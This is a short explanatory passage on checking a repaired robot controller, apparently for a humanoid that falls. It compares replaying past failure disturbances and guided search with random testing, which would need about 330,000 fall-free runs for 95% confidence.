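The methods are more reliable for checking a repair. An engineer can replay the disturbances that made the old version fail, then run a fresh search on the new one, because the repair may have moved the weakness elsewhere. For a failure as rare as the humanoid's falls, random testing would need about 330,000 runs without a fall to show with 95% confidence that the rate had dropped at all. A guided search can expose a bad repair much sooner, although a search that finds nothing does not prove the repair worked.
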